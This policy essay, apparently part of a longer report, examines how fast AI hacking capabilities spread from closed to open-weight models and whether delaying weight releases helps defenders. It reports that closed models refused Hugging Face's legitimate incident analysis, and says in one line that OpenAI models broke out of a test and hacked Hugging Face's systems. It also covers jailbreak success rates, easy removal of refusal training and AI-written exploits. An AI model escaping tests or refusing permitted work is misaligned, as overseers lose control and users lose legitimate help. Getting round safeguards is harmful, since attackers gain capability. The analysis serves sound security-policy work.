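Researchers told Axios in July that three barriers to criminal use were starting to fall: restricted access, high cost and little incentive to change. The first two are falling partly because attackers steal credentials, which let them use a strong model at someone else's expense. Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. But Walton said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models required a lot of expertise and computing power.

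Lack of incentive may be the longest-lasting barrier to adoption, because offenders whose existing methods still work have little reason to learn a new tool. Most ShinyHunters intrusions still began with stolen credentials, and AI only helped the attackers find and use them faster.

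## What the record implies for the timing of open-weight releases

A company that publishes an AI model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to decide beforehand whether and when to publish. The record of leaked code suggests that criminals may start using a downloadable model within a week or ignore it for years. Delaying release helps only if attackers would otherwise have been ready to use the model soon, defenders use the extra time, and nobody else publishes an equally capable model first.

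These questions were fairly abstract until 2026, when Chinese companies released open-weight models that could find flaws in software and write working exploits with little human help.

### Four dates

A new AI capability can reach organized crime in four stages. It appears in a closed model, then in an open-weight one. A supplier then packages the open-weight model as a product for people who don't understand the model, and criminal groups start to use the product regularly. The table dates these stages for one capability, writing exploits without human help.

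| Stage | Who sets the date | Writing exploits without human help |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model can do it | The leading AI companies | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| An open-weight model can do it | Developers of open-weight models | August 2026 (GLM-5.3) |
| A supplier sells it as a product | Specialist suppliers | No publicly known case |
| Groups use the product regularly | Offenders, and those who defend against them | No publicly known case |

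Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected organizations. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and exploit flaws on its own, work that would take professionals days. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

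The developer of an open-weight model controls only when the weights come out. The later steps toward criminal adoption shift with that date if suppliers need the weights to start work. But a supplier who has already built a service around an older model may only need to swap in the new one.

Offenders can also use closed models without waiting for open-weight ones, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did with Claude. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and edited his CV on the computer he was attacking from, so he was hardly an expert. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Holding back an open-weight model would not prevent crimes like his, although the company running a closed model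 can close the account once it notices.

### How long defenders have

The preparation window is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and its appearing in open-weight ones. The most careful estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technical person with little security experience to ones suited to someone with ten years of it. AISI then compared the two models' release dates with those of closed models that had scored about as well.

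It also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Where closed models had been | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
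| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index | The best closed models | 6–7 months |

The row for CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In AISI's earlier tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the window seemed to be closing. The newest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes that less certain. That analysis, for the research organization Epoch AI, combines results differently. Models also don't improve smoothly, so the gap can look wide or narrow depending on which company released a model most recently.

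Test results also differ on how close open-weight models have come to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models of similar capability "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 at about the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

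An open-weight model may match the best closed models at one part of a break-in and stay months behind them at another. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's tests GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly ahead of the best closed models. At exploiting flaws in well-protected software it scored 54.4%, while Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0%.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the same unevenness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never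 managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

These simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They have no defenders or security software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Each network has a built-in route to the end, and the attacker starts with access to the network. Success is therefore good evidence that a model could attack a small, badly protected company, but weak evidence that it could attack a bank. AISI also used only a few of these networks, and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models because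 it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

### What the open models cost, and what they refuse

AISI found the open-weight models much cheaper than the closed models they matched:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both solved every time | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
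| The same, for another pair | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and running a model elsewhere may cost a different amount. The difference between $85 and $1.19 hardly matters to a gang that expects a million-dollar ransom, but it matters much more for crimes that earn a little from each of many victims. In the hypothetical example of the scam compounds, a tenfold fall in the price of AI was enough to undercut captive workers, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper per task than the model it matched. However, AISI tested only hacking, so its results do not show that the cheap models can keep up a convincing romance with a victim.

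Guardrails did little to slow the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but did not keep refusing, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But even if an open-weight model shipped with better guardrails, anyone with the weights could often undo its refusal training easily.

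Offenders who use open-weight models do not have to keep searching for new jailbreaks, because they need to remove the guardrails from a downloaded model only once.

### From weights to a working tool

Nobody has measured how long criminals need to package an open-weight model, but an experiment by Epoch AI gives some idea. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the time between the publication of a fix for the Firefox browser and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and wrote attacks that could read files from a visitor's computer, succeeding against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

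Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, but the researchers had spent more than $100,000 to get that far. A supplier could pay for that preparation once and spread the cost over many customers, as with a botnet or a phishing kit. Split among 200 customers, $100,000 would come to $500 each.

Epoch AI published the result about two months after the weights came out, which gives a rough estimate of how long a skilled, well-funded team needs to get one attack working reliably. Criminals might be slower, since they would also have to lure victims to the page and profit from the stolen files. A similar sum spent on attacking Chrome produced nothing. The most recent Firefox attacks also needed an extra, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

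The Firefox work only partly resembles the reuse of leaked attack code, because EternalBlue did one thing, while a language model can write malware, sort stolen data and negotiate with victims. This makes it harder to predict which of an offender's shortages a general model will relieve. It may well supply the break-in skills that many ransomware affiliates lack, but it cannot open a bank account in person, as a money mule does.

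A leaked exploit also loses value as people update their computers, whereas published weights can become more useful. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* attributes all the improvement to further training. That training more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploitation, and Z.ai writes that the cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Other people could in principle do something similar with weights that are already public, though few have Z.ai's resources. A safety test on the day of release can therefore miss abilities that further training adds months later.

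Open-weight models are harder to use than leaked code because they need more computing power. Mirai ran on cheap cameras, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. Most offenders would have to rent machines or buy access from someone who runs the model. Hosting companies could then notice abuse, and police would have a server to seize, but Ament and colleagues tried several providers, including Z.ai, and none of them blocked the work.

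### What a delay would buy

The following example uses invented figures. Defenders fix half the remaining weaknesses every four months, starting when a closed model first gains the ability to exploit them. An equally capable open-weight model comes out five months after the closed one. If a supplier then needs p months to package it and the developer delays release by d months, the share of weaknesses still exposed when criminals begin to use the product is

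exposed = (1/2)^((5 + d + p) / 4)

| Time needed for packaging | Exposed with no delay | Exposed with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None, because a product is waiting for a better model | 42% | 25% |
| 3 months | 25% | 15% |
| 12 months | 5% | 3% |

A three-month delay always removes about 40% of the remaining exposure. That is a reduction of ten percentage points when packaging takes three months, but only about two when it takes a year, because by then defenders have fixed nearly everything. Delay is therefore most useful for models that offenders can use almost immediately. A developer can also lengthen p by making a model harder to package, and each month this adds helps exactly as much as a month of delay.

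A delay does the most good when defenders work at a moderate speed. If they halved the exposure every month, less than 1% would remain at first criminal use even without a delay. If they took two years to halve it, a three-month delay would reduce the share remaining at first criminal use only from 79% to 73%.

Real defenders don't work this smoothly. Some computers never get updates, so old exploits such as EternalBlue stay useful for years. Fixes also reveal the flaws they repair, as the Firefox experiment showed, so a burst of them may give attackers new targets for a few days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then delivering them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but the exploits took less than two days to develop.

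The example fits software better than fraud. A programmer can fix a flaw in an afternoon, but British banks took about three years to move shoppers to chip-and-PIN cards. If AI makes phone scams more convincing, the remedy may be slower payments or better checks on new accounts, and a window of four to seven months is a short time to introduce either.

All of this assumes that nobody else releases an equal model. If a rival releases one on the original date, the delay achieves nothing. If the rival releases it a month after that date, the delay cuts exposure from 25% to 21% instead of to 15%. Rivals have been close behind one another. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights in late July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's about a month later. The two models tied on a general index of ability, though not on hacking. A delay is therefore most useful when the developer has a clear lead, and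 does very little when the developer is catching up.

### Delay, withhold or release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the example above, a two-week delay would reduce exposure from 25% to 23%. That is enough time to check what a model can do and warn the makers of a few important programs, but not to repair much. Judging by tests that Fasano and colleagues ran afterwards, the delay also did not lead to strong safeguards.

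Anthropic and OpenAI prefer to give defenders early access to closed models. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began with Mythos Preview, trusted organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This approach uses the preparation window and does not depend on other developers' restraint. But the flaws must still be fixed after they are found, and Anthropic decides who counts as a trusted defender. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai objected to this, arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools.

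Z.ai has a commercial interest in that argument, but the AI company Hugging Face provided an example in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked into its systems. The company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the leading closed models refused because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) adds that this kept the company's sensitive data in-house. AISI's safety researchers also need open weights for some of their work.

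Others would withhold the weights of any model above some level of capability. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes that developers release a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it would benefit if other developers withheld their weights.

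However, a threshold binds only the companies that accept it. In CFG's example from 2025, Anthropic judged that its new model might help people make dangerous weapons and restricted it, while DeepSeek published a model with better general scores and few constraints. CFG takes this as a reason for common standards, but it is equally a reason to doubt that any one company's threshold delays much.

A developer can also publish a model after removing a particular ability. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) recommends controls on specific dangerous capabilities rather than on whole models. Moonshot came close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about hacking from its training data while keeping general programming material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking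 test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the removal. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, but the model still did better than its predecessor. The filtering seems to have had little downside for Moonshot, though a model that learns general programming evidently still gains a good deal of hacking skill.

Supporters of open release usually ask for evidence of marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The test is sensible, and much of the record on crime supports it, since free tools often gave offenders nothing they lacked. But the result depends on which models a new release is compared with. Moonshot says it does not want to release weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier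 includes closed models, an open-weight model could match the best of them and still meet this standard, even though offenders would gain a version without monitoring or bans. If each new model is compared only with the last open-weight one, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Lambert, who writes about open models, argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, and reconsiders that claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). GLM-5.3 seemed to Lambert to have reached the same level as Mythos Preview, and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", and some large hacks followed. Lambert still largely holds the original view but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right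 word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software.

Two months without a catastrophe is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, whom Lambert quotes, said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". But two months is too short to show much about slower harm, because Babuk's source code took about a year to spread widely among ransomware gangs. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, since a rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are succeeding in using AI to find flaws.

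Another group thinks the capability will spread whatever developers do, and that society should use the time before then to adapt. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that the first model to reach a capability is expensive but later ones are cheap, so keeping it from spreading for good would require ever more intrusive controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, makes a similar case and describes measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. Uren reaches much the same conclusion about hacking, and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

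The record of criminal adoption mostly favours adaptation. Booters survived a decade of seizures, while robocalls about car warranties collapsed once phone companies blocked them. But adaptation and delay conflict less than their advocates suggest, because a buffer is only useful if it is long enough. With the figures above, if packaging takes three months, a four-month window leaves 30% of weaknesses exposed at first criminal use and a seven-month window leaves 18%. A delay of a few months by the leading developer would be worthwhile, provided that defenders know it is coming and have work planned for it.

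### The dispute over Chinese models

Most of the models in this debate are Chinese, so the timing of their release has become part of a trade dispute. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren, citing a source close to the administration, reports that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. Even some people at those companies doubt that distillation explains much, including Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that it could not account for Kimi K3's performance.

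The American companies have a commercial problem as well as a security one. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American investment in frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That makes it hard to know how much of the alarm about hacking is about competition, though AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, measured the hacking capability themselves.

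An American ban on using Chinese weights would do little about crime, because it would bind companies such as Hugging Face while offenders could download copies elsewhere. Limits in China would apply before the weights were released, and policy there was moving in that direction by October. China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment in late October. It names technologies made for hacking, and it is unclear how officials would apply it to a general model that learned to hack as a by-product of learning to program.

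The Chinese developer Moonshot had meanwhile filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro but still planned to publish its weights by 4 November. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was already public. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Chinese companies have had good reasons to publish, since openness wins them users abroad who might not otherwise try their products. Uren expects Beijing to lose patience with open releases as the models become more dangerous. If it does, the preparation window could lengthen by more than any single company's delay would add, until developers in another country catch up.
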